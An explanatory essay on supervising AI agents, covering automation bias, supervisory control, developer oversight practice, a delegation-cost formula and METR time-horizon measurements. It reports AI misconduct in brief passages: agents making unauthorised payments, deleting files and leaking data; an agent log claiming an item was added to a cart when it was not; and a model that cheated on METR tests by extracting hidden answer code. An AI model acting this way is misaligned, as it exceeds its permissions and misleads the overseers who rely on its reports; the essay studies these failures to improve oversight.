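# Supervising and Directing AI Systems That Act: Skills, Oversight Practices and Training

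## What changes when a system acts instead of finding information

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools and changing things outside the conversation, such as files, records or messages. An agent's supervisor is the person who directs it, checks its work and can stop it, whatever their job title. Oversight is everything the supervisor does to keep the agent's work acceptable, from setting limits beforehand to reviewing the results at the end. People in power stations and cockpits have done similar work for decades, but it is newer to office workers, teachers and students, whose training in information systems has mostly been about finding information.

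### Finding information

A search engine, library catalogue or legal database takes a query and returns sources. The person opens some of them, judges which to believe and then acts, for example by citing an article, prescribing a drug or filing a claim. If the database returns an outdated article, it does no harm until somebody relies on it, and the reader has a chance to notice the date before then.

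Librarians call the matching skills information literacy. In *Presidential Committee on Information Literacy* (1989), the American Library Association (ALA) gave the founding definition, which is that an information-literate person can recognise when they need information and can locate, evaluate and use it. The business cases in that report are about people who failed to look for information. At one manufacturer, three scientists and four technicians worked for a year on what they thought was a patentable invention. A librarian then found that an existing patent claimed some of it. The company had spent almost $500,000, and a literature search at the start would have cost about $300. People at the company, not an information system, made every decision that spent the money.

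Eleven years later, *Information Literacy Competency Standards for Higher Education* (Iannuzzi, Eisenberg and colleagues, 2000) turned the definition into five standards and 22 performance indicators for students. Under these standards, students should list keywords and synonyms, combine them with Boolean operators (AND, OR, NOT), compare sources for accuracy, authority, timeliness and bias, and know the correct syntax of a citation. The Association of College & Research Libraries (ACRL), which had issued the standards, later widened the idea in its *Framework for Information Literacy for Higher Education* (2016), adding an understanding of how people produce and value information. All three definitions end with a person using what they have found, a step that an agent can also take over.

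### Systems that write

When a language model drafts a report, a letter or a piece of code, the human no longer writes the text and often no longer chooses its sources. A reader can check a search result against the page it came from, but a generated paragraph may have no such page. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces how this changed the checker's job. With older systems, the checker assessed a single output, such as a prediction or a risk score. Long text or code often has no single correct answer to compare it with, and it may contain hallucinations, which are fabricated statements presented as fact.

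The user now has to establish independently whether the text is true, which can mean finding the source that a human writer would have started from. Any error is in the text itself, but the way the text reads gives little help in recognising it. According to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, readers accept a recommendation more readily, and put less effort into thinking of an alternative, when it is written in fluent, coherent prose. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took ChatGPT's fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Trusting citations was sensible when a citation was decent evidence that somebody had read the source, but that no longer holds. A wrong paragraph still has no effect until someone relies on it, and in that respect writing systems remain close to search.

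### Systems that operate software

An action is a step that changes the world or a record, such as pressing the payment button on a booking page. Loading the page only returns information. When an agent operates the software, the human no longer makes each click or has a moment to hesitate before it. The human is instead responsible for deciding beforehand what the agent may touch and finding out afterwards what it changed. By the time anyone can judge an error, it has already taken effect. Mitchell and colleagues give examples from the research literature of agents that edit or delete files without notice, leak sensitive data and make unauthorised payments.

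Supervisors usually find out what an agent changed by reading its trace, the record of its plan, steps, tool calls and stated reasons, but the trace can mislead them. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology firm used Magentic-UI, an interface to an agent that can work a web browser, run code and handle files. One task was to put a Hawaiian pizza in a restaurant's online cart, and one participant wanted garlic puffs and fries as well. The log listed three items as added, and the participant believed it, but the cart held only two. A search engine user judges the text on the screen, whereas an agent's supervisor has to check whether that text matches what happened elsewhere, in this case by opening the cart.

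Agents also fail at tasks that only require finding information. In the same study, the pizza order went wrong in one of nine completed attempts. A question about how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, which required only looking up prices and doing arithmetic, went wrong in ten of twelve, most often because the agent estimated a youth price it had not found. The numbers are tiny and the tasks were not matched for difficulty, so the rates mean little. The two kinds of error differ in whether the user can still catch them before they have consequences. A family can check the aquarium's prices before buying a pass, but a paid order for the wrong food is already on its way. Magentic-UI asks for the user's approval before any irreversible action.

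### Systems that grade

A system that grades returns a mark, rank or score that judges a person or their work. This resembles a search result, but it concerns a third person who did not choose the tool and is not using it. The user no longer has to read the work closely and weigh it against a standard, but must justify the judgement to the person being judged, which is difficult without having read the work closely. An error shows up on a transcript or in a rejection letter. The person it harms may be the only one with a reason to look for it, and may have no way of knowing how the mark came about.

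In older research on algorithmic decisions, a person received the algorithm's output and made the decision. In a 2019 experiment described in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Green and Chen gave participants a defendant's pretrial case file, with or without an algorithmic risk score, and asked them to decide. The usual names for oversight arrangements come from the same setting. A human "in the loop" approves each decision, a human "on the loop" watches and steps in on exceptions, and a human "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that designers had in mind a classifier whose output a human receives. If a grading system can write the mark into the record itself, nobody receives the mark first unless somebody builds in that step.

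### An invented case: 200 essays

Actual products mix these functions. Another Magentic-UI task was to find every appetizer with tuna on a recipe site and save the list to a file in alphabetical order, so the search ended in an action. The following invented case mixes all of the functions.

A college lecturer has 200 first-year essays to mark. She gives an agent the essays, the marking scheme, a login to the college records system and access to her email account. The agent is to mark each essay, write a paragraph of feedback, enter the mark in the records and email the student. It will also have to look things up, such as the college's penalty for late work.

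Suppose the college website still has an old policy page with a ten-mark penalty for late essays, while the current penalty is five. A lecturer using a search engine might open the old page too, but she might notice the date at the top. If she missed it, she would apply the wrong penalty to one essay at a time, and a colleague or a puzzled student might correct her along the way. When the agent opens the same page, it records 23 wrong marks and emails 23 students within minutes. The retrieval mistake is the same, but the lecturer has done nothing since starting the agent and has had no occasion to question the penalty.

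How bad this is depends on reversibility, meaning how fully, quickly and easily someone can undo an action. Reversibility varies between steps of the same job. She can easily rewrite feedback that hasn't been sent. Correcting a mark in the records would take her an afternoon, and is possible only if the system permits it and no exam board has used the figure yet. She can follow an email with a correction but cannot unsend it, and the student who read the first message may already have dropped the course. She can repair the 23 marks only if she can tell which 23 they are, so reversibility also depends partly on the quality of the trace.

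The lecturer's position is also awkward because she is both the user and the overseer, an overlap that Mitchell and colleagues see in commercial AI products generally. She ought to slow down the same marking that she wants finished.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without seeking independent evidence. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, gives the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues: people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing." This leads to two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, as when the agent flags six essays as possible plagiarism and the lecturer misses a seventh because she never looks for one. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice, as when the agent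 proposes a mark of 48 for an essay that deserves 60 and the lecturer accepts it.

The concept of automation bias came out of studies in aviation and healthcare. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* covers software that warns doctors about drug interactions. A false warning can put a doctor off a suitable medicine, and a missing one can let a dangerous prescription through. The causes of automation bias remain in dispute. Some studies link commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice, to looking at less of the information needed to check it. Others have found that some people follow wrong advice even after gathering that information. If so, telling supervisors to check more carefully will help only some of them.

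The bias also occurs with current AI tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they already thought well of AI. A randomised study of physicians, summarised in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, found that a language model influenced their diagnoses even when it was wrong.

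Automation complacency is a related idea. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people who work with an imperfect system are least likely to catch its errors when it has generally been reliable, when they are doing several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift. The lecturer at essay 180 fits this description fairly well.

Most of these findings come from settings where a machine makes a suggestion and a person accepts or rejects it. When an agent has permission to act, its errors can take effect without anyone approving them. The lecturer therefore has to make an effort even to find out that there was something to correct, whereas the annotators' effort went into correcting a suggestion already in front of them.

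### Supervisory control

Engineers developed a vocabulary for this situation long before language models. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) reports on a February 1983 workshop of nine specialists, who had in mind aircraft, undersea vehicles, chemical plants, power stations and factory robots. They took the term "supervisory control" from the management of people, where a supervisor gives general directives and staff translate them into detailed actions, then summarize the results for the supervisor. When a computer replaces the staff, the human's work becomes intermittent instead of continuous and involves more thinking than steering. Also in 1983, Bainbridge described the ironies of automation, by which operators lose the skills they need when the machine fails.

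The human's part runs in a cycle of five steps:

1. Planning: deciding what the computer should do, including the subgoals on the way.
2. Instructing: programming that plan into the computer.
3. Monitoring: watching the automatic operation and making small adjustments.
4. Intervening: breaking in to stop a task, start another or deal with an emergency by hand.
5. Learning: taking from the experience whatever will improve the next plan.

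Feedback runs between the steps at different speeds. Adjustments within monitoring happen almost immediately, interventions lead to new instructions after some delay, and learning informs planning only over long intervals. A short essay by Sheridan in *Automation* lists six functions, adding diagnosis between monitoring and intervening. The addition is useful because a supervisor can notice a problem without knowing its cause. For example, a lecturer who sees that the marks look low still has to find the old policy page.

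Sheridan and Hennessy also distinguish a strict sense of supervisory control from a loose one. In the strict sense, the computer acts on new information through its own sensors and effectors, with only blanket authorisation from the human. In the loose sense, it only works out the details of a command or condenses data for display. They add that the supervisor may be unable to tell which is happening, since in both cases they see and act through the computer. The participant with the pizza order was in that position when they read a log and mistook it for the cart.

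The scheme applies imperfectly to the 200 essays. An operator sets a valve to a number, whereas the lecturer writes instructions in ordinary English that an agent can interpret in several ways. The scheme also has no step for reviewing finished work, presumably because a power station runs continuously and doesn't produce separate pieces of work to review.

### What developers do when they supervise agents

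Laws such as the EU's AI Act now require human oversight of high-risk systems, but researchers have rarely studied how people oversee agents in their daily work. Programmers took up agents early, so software development is a natural place to study this. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom used agents every day, for about an hour each in July and August 2025. They counted a system as an agent if it planned and acted by itself towards a user's goal, using tools and interacting with its environment. This excluded software that only completes a line of code. The interviewer did not define oversight and asked participants what they did before, during and after an agent's run.

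Four forms of work emerged. *A priori control* means setting boundaries before giving an agent any task. One engineering manager kept adding to a list of things the agent must never delete, and another participant called the file of standing instructions his most important asset. Others kept the default settings. *Co-planning* means drafting the plan with the agent and dividing the job into pieces small enough to test separately. Developers put effort into planning to avoid repairs later. One of them, exasperated with an agent's plans, would write the few crucial lines of code himself and give them to the agent as an example.

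*Real-time monitoring*, which is central to the 1984 scheme, hardly took place. Most participants did not make a point of reading the agent's reasoning as it worked. They noticed trouble through rough cues, such as a run taking too long. One said he had given up correcting agents midway because they did not get back on track, so he stopped them, rewrote the prompt and started again. Participants talked most about *post hoc review*, the checking of finished output, but the supervisory-control cycle has no step for it. How thoroughly they reviewed depended on the stakes. A developer working on a large shared system read and approved every line, while another let the agent "run wild" on demonstration software. Reviewing an agent's code was also harder than reading one's own. One participant took a long time to work out how to change a font size because she had not written the program.

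To get through the volume, developers relied on shortcuts, and Dhanorkar and colleagues identify four:

- They judged the agent's plan and assumed that the work had followed it.
- They treated code that passed its tests as correct.
- They skimmed outputs and change summaries for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when the subject was new to them. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit."

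Each of these shortcuts has an obvious weakness. An agent can depart from its plan. Code can pass its tests and still not work, as research cited by Dhanorkar and colleagues has documented. Trusting an agent in unfamiliar territory is automation bias, as they also note, and developers who do this rely on the agent most where they are least able to check it. Even so, Dhanorkar and colleagues defend the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to systems that produce more than anyone can read. Mitchell and colleagues, in a paper that shares Passi as a co-author, draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the same interviews and expect a future of "suboptimal control." Which view is right depends on how often a shortcut lets a serious error through. The interviews cannot settle this, because the study recorded what people said about their own habits and did not measure errors.

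The sample limits the findings further. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. This was not planned, but confidentiality agreements made developers at other firms reluctant to talk. The five outsiders gave similar accounts, which is somewhat reassuring despite their small number. Nearly everyone had a generous computing budget, so the cost of running an agent barely affected their decisions. The four forms also partly reflect the interview questions, since interviewers who ask about before, during and after tend to get answers in that order. The researchers acknowledge this and call the structure an organising device.

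The finding on live monitoring is probably the least likely to last. On production software, these developers mostly handed over tasks that took an agent from a few dozen seconds to a minute, and the authors suspect that this is why nobody watched. That reason would not apply to a job that runs for an afternoon and sends emails as it goes. Developers also have aids that the lecturer lacks. She has no test to run on a paragraph of feedback, whereas they can run the code, test it and usually restore an earlier version of the file.

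## Deciding what to hand over

The lecturer in the invented case gave an agent 200 essays without first asking whether marking was a suitable job for it. That question comes before any of the oversight the developers described. Delegating a task also gives the agent authority to take the actions the task requires, so the answer depends on more than whether the agent usually does such work well. If one result in ten is wrong and goes straight to a student, the nine good ones may not make up for it. But an agent that fails half the time can still be worth using if the supervisor can spot failures quickly.

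### The cost of delegating

Six things bear on the decision: the agent's chance of success, the time it takes to state the task, the time it takes to check the result, the chance that the check catches bad work, the harm if it doesn't, and how far anyone can undo that harm. A simple formula puts them into one unit, minutes of working time:

Expected cost of delegating = s + v + (1 − p) × [d × r + (1 − d) × L]

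- s is the time to specify the task.
- v is the time to check the result.
- p is the chance that the work is acceptable.
- d is the chance that the supervisor catches the work if it is bad.
- r is the time to redo bad work after catching it.
- L is the loss if bad work slips through, converted into minutes.

The supervisor spends s and v on every delegated task. The square brackets hold the average loss from a piece of bad work, which occurs only in the fraction 1 − p of cases. Delegation is worthwhile if the total is less than h, the time the supervisor would need to do the task by hand. Reversibility has no symbol because it is already reflected in L. If someone can undo a mistake in ten minutes, L is those ten minutes plus any harm the mistake did in the meantime.

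Suppose the lecturer needs a table of the year's marks, which would take her two hours to compile (h = 120). Explaining the job to an agent takes 10 minutes and checking the table takes 15. The agent gets it right 80% of the time, she catches 60% of the bad tables, and redoing one takes the full 120 minutes. If she did this 100 times, 80 tables would be right and would take her 25 minutes each. She would catch 12 of the 20 bad ones, which would take 145 minutes each, and miss the other eight.

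The time lost to those eight depends on who uses the table. If it is for a chat with colleagues and a mistake wastes an hour (L = 60), delegating takes 44 minutes on average, including the time lost to mistakes, and is clearly worth it. If the exam board uses it to decide who passes, and correcting a mistake takes fifty hours of staff time (L = 3,000), the average is 279 minutes, more than twice as long as doing the job by hand.

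| Average cost in minutes | Mistake costs 60 | Mistake costs 3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Do it by hand | 120 | 120 |
| Delegate and check for 15 minutes | 44 | 279 |
| Delegate and don't check | 22 | 610 |

At the lower stakes the check wastes time, because redoing a bad table takes longer than dealing with the effects of the mistake. Checking is worthwhile only when v is less than (1 − p) × d × (L − r). For the exam board, the right-hand side is about 346 minutes, so a 15-minute check is well worth doing, but it still catches too few bad tables to make delegation worthwhile. For that, she would have to catch about 88% of them instead of 60%, or find an agent that is right about 93% of the time.

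A better check usually takes longer, which further raises the share of bad tables she must catch. If her check took an hour, she would have to catch about 95% of them, and if it took more than 86 minutes, even a perfect check would not save her anything. Lowering L, for instance by letting the agent write only to a draft, may be easier than improving the check.

The formula assumes that the lecturer never rejects a good table and never makes a mistake herself. Wrongly rejecting one good table in ten would add only about 10 minutes, but her own mistakes matter much more. If she gets 5% of her own tables wrong and nobody notices, doing the job by hand comes to 270 minutes at the exam board's stakes. Delegating comes to 297, because the tables she redoes can also be wrong. The difference is small enough to remove most of the case against using the agent. People who compare an agent's error rate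 with zero, rather than with their own, will delegate too little.

Harm is also hard to measure in minutes when it falls on somebody else. Fifty hours is a reasonable figure for correcting a table, but no number of staff minutes can sensibly represent the harm to a student who has left the course because of the error.

### Mollick's version

The formula builds on the "Equation of Agentic Work" in Ethan Mollick's 2026 One Useful Thing post, *Management as AI superpower*. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the University of Pennsylvania, compares the time a person would need to do the whole task with the time needed to request, wait for and evaluate an AI's attempt, taking into account the probability that the attempt is good enough. His numbers come from GDPval, an OpenAI study in which experts judged work by other experts and by AI models. The tasks took people seven hours on average,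 and the results took an hour to check. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 models, now several versions old, tied with or beat the human experts 72% of the time.

Mollick concludes that someone who tried the AI first on every task, and did the failures by hand, would save an average of three hours per task. Subtracting the one-hour check and the expected time spent on failures (28% of seven hours) from the original seven hours leaves about four, so his estimate presumably allows about an hour for writing the prompt.

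His equation leaves out bad work that passes the check, and including it can change whether delegating saves time. If the person caught 60% of the failures and each one they missed led to fifty lost hours, delegating would take 7.8 hours on average, not counting prompting, compared with seven by hand. The 72% also doesn't quite measure p, since a report can be better than an expert's and still be unacceptable, or worse and still be usable.

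Mollick also argues that knowing the subject improves several of the terms at once, because an expert gives better instructions, notices more errors and corrects them faster. That seems right, though his evidence comes from a four-day class with no comparison group. Most of the students were executive MBA students and few had ever coded, but he judged their prototypes to be far ahead of what earlier classes had managed in a semester. One reader of the post objected that explaining an idea to an agent often improves the idea, in which case some of the time in s is useful whatever the agent produces.

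### Why the chance of success is hard to judge

The lecturer would overestimate p from her own experience. Out of 100 tables, she rejects 12 and unknowingly accepts eight bad ones, so the agent seems to her to succeed 88% of the time when the true figure is 80%. Those eight also seem to have saved her time until the exam board finds the mistakes.

Experience with an agent on one task is also a poor guide to how it will do on another. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) gives success rates for agents working unaided inside the company. They succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, the long computation that produces a model, but at only 35% of jobs that involved launching one. For writing the code that runs finished models for users, the rate was 25%. Someone who had watched an agent monitor training runs well for a month might reasonably let it launch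 one, but at that rate it would fail about two times in three.

Overall success rates are rising quickly. OpenAI estimates that between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI produced these estimates internally about its own product, and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports the company's caveat that some of the rise may come from changes in which tasks its researchers delegate.

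Delegation can save time even when an agent fails more often than it succeeds. For a three-hour task with the same 25 minutes of specifying and checking, using an agent that succeeds 46% of the time takes the researcher about 122 minutes on average, compared with 180 by hand. This figure assumes that the researcher catches every failure. That assumption matters a great deal, and researchers who can run the code are better able to meet it than a lecturer reading feedback.

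### Long tasks

Small error rates add up over a long task. If a job has n steps, each step succeeds with probability q, and one failure spoils the whole job, the chance of success is qⁿ. At 99% per step, a 20-step job succeeds 82% of the time and a 100-step job 37% of the time. For a 20-step job to succeed 95% of the time, each step must succeed about 99.7% of the time.

This calculation assumes that steps fail independently and that failures go uncorrected. Neither assumption is quite true of agents. They sometimes notice and fix a mistake, which makes the real chance of success higher than the product. Their mistakes can also share a cause, as when one outdated policy page produced 23 wrong marks in the invented case. Shared causes make an error-free batch more likely than the calculation suggests, but the batches that do contain errors tend to contain many.

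The calculation also depends on what counts as failure. Suppose the agent marks 200 essays and has an independent 99% chance of marking each one correctly. The chance that all 200 marks are right is only 13%, but on average two will be wrong. These errors matter much less if someone can correct them individually than if the results are useless unless every mark is right.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures how task length affects agents' success. It times skilled professionals on tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, has agents attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve to the agents' success rate against the time people took. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon is the length at which it predicts an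 80% success rate.

The 80% horizon is much shorter than the 50% horizon. In the forum post *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) quotes METR's horizons for GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in August 2025, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. To raise the success rate from 50% to 80%, a supervisor had to cut the task to less than a fifth of the length. Extending the same curve beyond the published results would put the 90% horizon at around nine minutes. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

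GPT-5 is now an old model, and the newest models exceed what the test can reliably measure. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence and described capabilities as getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that horizons had been doubling every four months.

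The gap between the two horizons persists as agents improve, since METR finds very similar trends at 50% and 80%. If the ratio for GPT-5 still holds and horizons keep doubling every four months, agents reach 80% reliability on tasks of a given length about ten months after they reach 50%. A supervisor who reads that agents "can now do" day-long tasks should probably wait most of a year before relying on them for one, and longer if errors would be serious.

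### Using a time horizon on one's own work

A horizon measures the difficulty of a task by how long a person takes to do it, and doesn't measure how long the agent can run. The people METR times are new to the project, like freelancers, and someone who knows the work would usually be quicker. A supervisor should therefore compare the horizon with the time a capable newcomer would take, which may be much longer than h. METR would count 200 essays as one short task done 200 times, just as it counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task.

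A model's chance of success on a particular task at its 50% horizon is often far from 50%. METR ran GPT-5 several times on each of a set of tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, which is close to the model's horizon. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So p was close to zero or one for most of these tasks, but the supervisor didn't know which.

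This makes asking again without changing anything less useful. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, a task would take two attempts on average, and retrying would often beat doing the work by hand. But on a task from the third that always fails, each retry just adds another result to check and another chance to accept a bad one. It makes more sense to retry after changing the instructions or the size of the task.

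METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and results that a program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result instead of a program. The November update added tasks that call for judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which is a concern for the lecturer because scoring arguments is a large part of marking essays.

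An automatic score can also overrate an agent. METR (2026) reported in June that it could not give a firm horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. The model had exploited faults in the test more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. This is worse for a supervisor than an ordinary failure because work that exploits faults in the check lowers both p and d.

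People disagree about how much all this shortens horizons on real work. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons badly overstate what agents do in practice, and that OpenAI's internal data show a growing gap. The November figures give him some support. If agents succeed 46% of the time on tasks of two to four hours, the 50% point on OpenAI's real work is around two or three hours, far below 16. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's researchers chose what to delegate and METR measures task length by how long newcomers take. For now, it seems safe to conclude that horizons are far shorter on real work than on benchmarks, but not to give an exact ratio.

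### How well people decide

The best evidence on people's own judgement comes from METR's trials with experienced open-source developers. Each developer listed tasks they already planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. In the original trial, from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). But the developers believed that AI was speeding them up (Bowley, 2026, *METR's developer productivity research*).

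Developers who were allowed to use AI could still do the task by hand, so anyone who always chose the faster method should not have been slower on average. The slowdown suggests that they often used AI when working by hand would have been faster, though they may have had other reasons, such as finding the work less tiring. The size of the slowdown is out of date because the tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's. It is less clear that the developers' mistaken impression of their own speed is out of date too.

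In February, METR (2026) explained why it could not simply repeat the measurement. A second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and covered more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took an estimated 18% less time (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the newcomers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. METR regards the data as unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

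If the tasks developers held back were the ones where AI helped most, the trial understates the benefit, and METR thinks this is likely. METR also thinks developers were faster with AI by early 2026 than a year before. But nobody timed the held-back tasks, so the trial cannot show that the developers were right about them. METR also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away, and developers who did something else while an agent worked found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

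People still give high estimates of how much AI helps them. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI and producing 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group. METR suspects that they had the earlier trial in mind. If so, knowing about the error makes people more cautious, but their lower estimates aren't necessarily more accurate.

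Software developers are unusual, but *Collaborating with AI Agents* (Ju and Aral, 2026) studied delegation among ordinary people. It recruited 2,234 Americans online to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Each person worked for 40 minutes with either another person or an AI agent, without being told which. The agent could chat, write copy, and choose or generate images, but only the human could submit an ad. Delegation, measured as the share of the text that the partner wrote, was 58% with an agent and 50% with a human. The human figure has to average 50% because each person in a pair is also the other's partner.

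People working with the agent submitted 50% more ads each. Independent raters scored their text about a third of a point higher on a seven-point scale and their images slightly lower. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where people saw them nearly five million times, and found no overall difference in performance between the two kinds of team. Among people with an AI partner, those who delegated more produced fewer ads, with better-rated text but not significantly better images. These last results are correlations, and people who write little themselves may differ in other ways.

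People seem to adjust as they go. In the minutes after someone praised the agent's work, the agent's share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points, which did not happen when both partners were human. Adjusting this way is a sensible way to learn p when both partners can see the work and a bad headline is easy to spot. It would work less well for the lecturer, because the 23 wrong marks look exactly like right ones.

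In the experiment, ads from people with an agent also resembled each other more, and heavier delegation was associated with less variety. Checking ads one at a time could not have revealed this problem, because each ad might be acceptable on its own while the campaign as a whole becomes repetitive. The same could happen with 200 paragraphs of feedback.

Ju and Aral had no group of people working alone, so they could not compare delegating with working alone. People paired with the agent made 50 percent more ads each than people in human pairs, but fewer ads per team, because the human pairs had two people working. The agent ran on GPT-4o in October 2024, so the split between good text and weak images may not hold for current models.

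Little is known about whether people get better at these decisions over months of practice. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 133 studies of people working with agents, published between 2007 and 2024. They found plenty of work on assigning roles and delegating, but little on how such teams improve over the long term.

A supervisor can at least test the agent on past work where the right answer is known, but a convincing trial needs more cases than most people would guess. For the exam-board table, the agent had to be right about 93% of the time. To be 95% confident of that from a clean record alone, the lecturer would need about 39 correct tables in a row, and she would have to check each far more carefully than she plans to later. Five correct tables, roughly the point where most people would stop checking, are compatible with an agent that fails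 almost half the time.

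## Setting the task and its limits before the work starts

Suppose the lecturer has tried the agent on last year's essays and decided to let it mark this year's. Before it starts, she has to say what she wants and limit what the agent can access or change. In the formula for the cost of delegating, a better instruction mainly raises p, the chance of acceptable work, and a tighter limit mainly lowers L, the loss when bad work goes unnoticed. People often write their limits into the instruction, which the agent might not follow.

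### Why an agent guesses

An agent given a vague request must act on one reading of it, and unless it stops to ask, the user finds out which reading only from the result. A search engine can return results for several readings and let the user choose. Someone who types "late essay penalty" gets the old policy, the current policy and perhaps another college's policy, and picks one. An agent that has to enter a mark for a late essay must apply just one of those policies.

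*ClarEval* (2026), a test of how coding agents handle ambiguous instructions, includes a simple case in which the user wants a list "organized". GPT-5 Coder asked whether that meant sorting, and in which direction. CodeLlama-70B, a weaker model, sorted the items by ID in ascending order without asking. The user may have wanted that, but if they wanted the items sorted by date, the code would still run and no error message would reveal the mistake.

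Some guesses change the conclusion of the work. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, removed individual conditions from the task documents of software projects but left the finished code unchanged. In one example, a program scores AI models on a test. If the document omits how to score unanswered questions, whoever writes the program has to choose a rule, and that choice can reverse the ranking of the models. Sun and colleagues then had eight AI models look for such unstated choices, but they found only some. A second AI therefore can't be relied on to find what the first one assumed.

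Agents can also be too literal. One developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that if you ask an agent for a route from X to Y with a break at T, it builds exactly that, when a good programmer would add a setting for the length of the stop. Another complained that on long projects the agent would make an important technical decision in one part, forget it, and decide differently a few hours later. In marking, this would be like rounding half marks up in essay 12 and down in essay 150.

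### What goes into the instruction

A workable instruction covers the purpose, the context, the acceptance criteria, what must not change, when to stop and ask, and what evidence to return. A task involving 200 essays needs all six, though a two-line task doesn't.

Knowing the purpose of a task helps settle choices that nobody foresaw. For example, the comment "the structure is weak" may be enough if essay feedback only has to justify a mark to an examiner, but it is nearly useless if the feedback is meant to help students with their next essay.

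Context means the facts that the agent can't find, or might find in the wrong version, such as the current late penalty and the names of students with extensions. Supervisors can easily leave it out because they know it so well. Experienced developers allow for security and maintenance without being told to, as Dhanorkar and colleagues point out, but an agent may need to be told.

Acceptance criteria are conditions, set before the work starts, that the result must meet. Writing them beforehand gives some protection against being won over by fluent prose. They also need to be specific enough to check. For an agent giving feedback on an essay, "good feedback" is too vague, and a better criterion is "names one strength and one thing to change, and points to a paragraph for each". The criteria that are easiest to check, such as length, are often the least important, and an agent can meet all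 of them with worthless feedback, so at least one criterion should require somebody to read the essay.

The instruction should also list what must stay the same. Developers in the interviews reread all of an agent's code after each correction, because a request to fix one thing could lead to unnecessary changes elsewhere. If the supervisor has listed the files that must not change, a before-and-after comparison will show in seconds whether any of them did.

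It is better to name the circumstances in which an agent should stop, such as when two documents give different rules or an essay has missing pages, than to tell it "Ask me if anything is unclear." An agent that has found the wrong answer may not think anything is unclear.

Finally, the supervisor should say what evidence the agent must return so that she can check the result without redoing the work. For a late penalty, this could be the submission time, the deadline and the rule. Ideally the submission time comes straight from the college system, since an agent's own account of what it did can be wrong, as it was when the diner's pizza extras were missing.

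Writing all this takes time, and the developers often couldn't tell in advance how much detail an agent would need. One specified the programming language even when it seemed obvious. Past some point, explaining a task takes longer than doing it. Agents that could work out what was missing and ask for it would save a lot of effort.

### Whether agents ask

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this on 500 real software problems that reviewers had judged complete enough to solve. A language model shortened each description, removing details such as code snippets and error messages. Coding agents then worked from the full description, the short one, or the short one with a simulated user who knew the missing details.

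Agents given only the short description almost never asked questions unless told to. When the researchers required them to ask, they succeeded up to 74% more often than with the short description alone. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of the success rate it had when given the full description, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

Knowing when to ask is the harder skill. In a second experiment, the researchers gave agents either the full or the short description and varied how strongly the prompt encouraged questions. The results below are for the strongest version, which told agents that asking was critical to success.

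| Agent's model | Failed to ask when details were missing | Asked when nothing was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 10% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 66% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 94% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6% | 93% |
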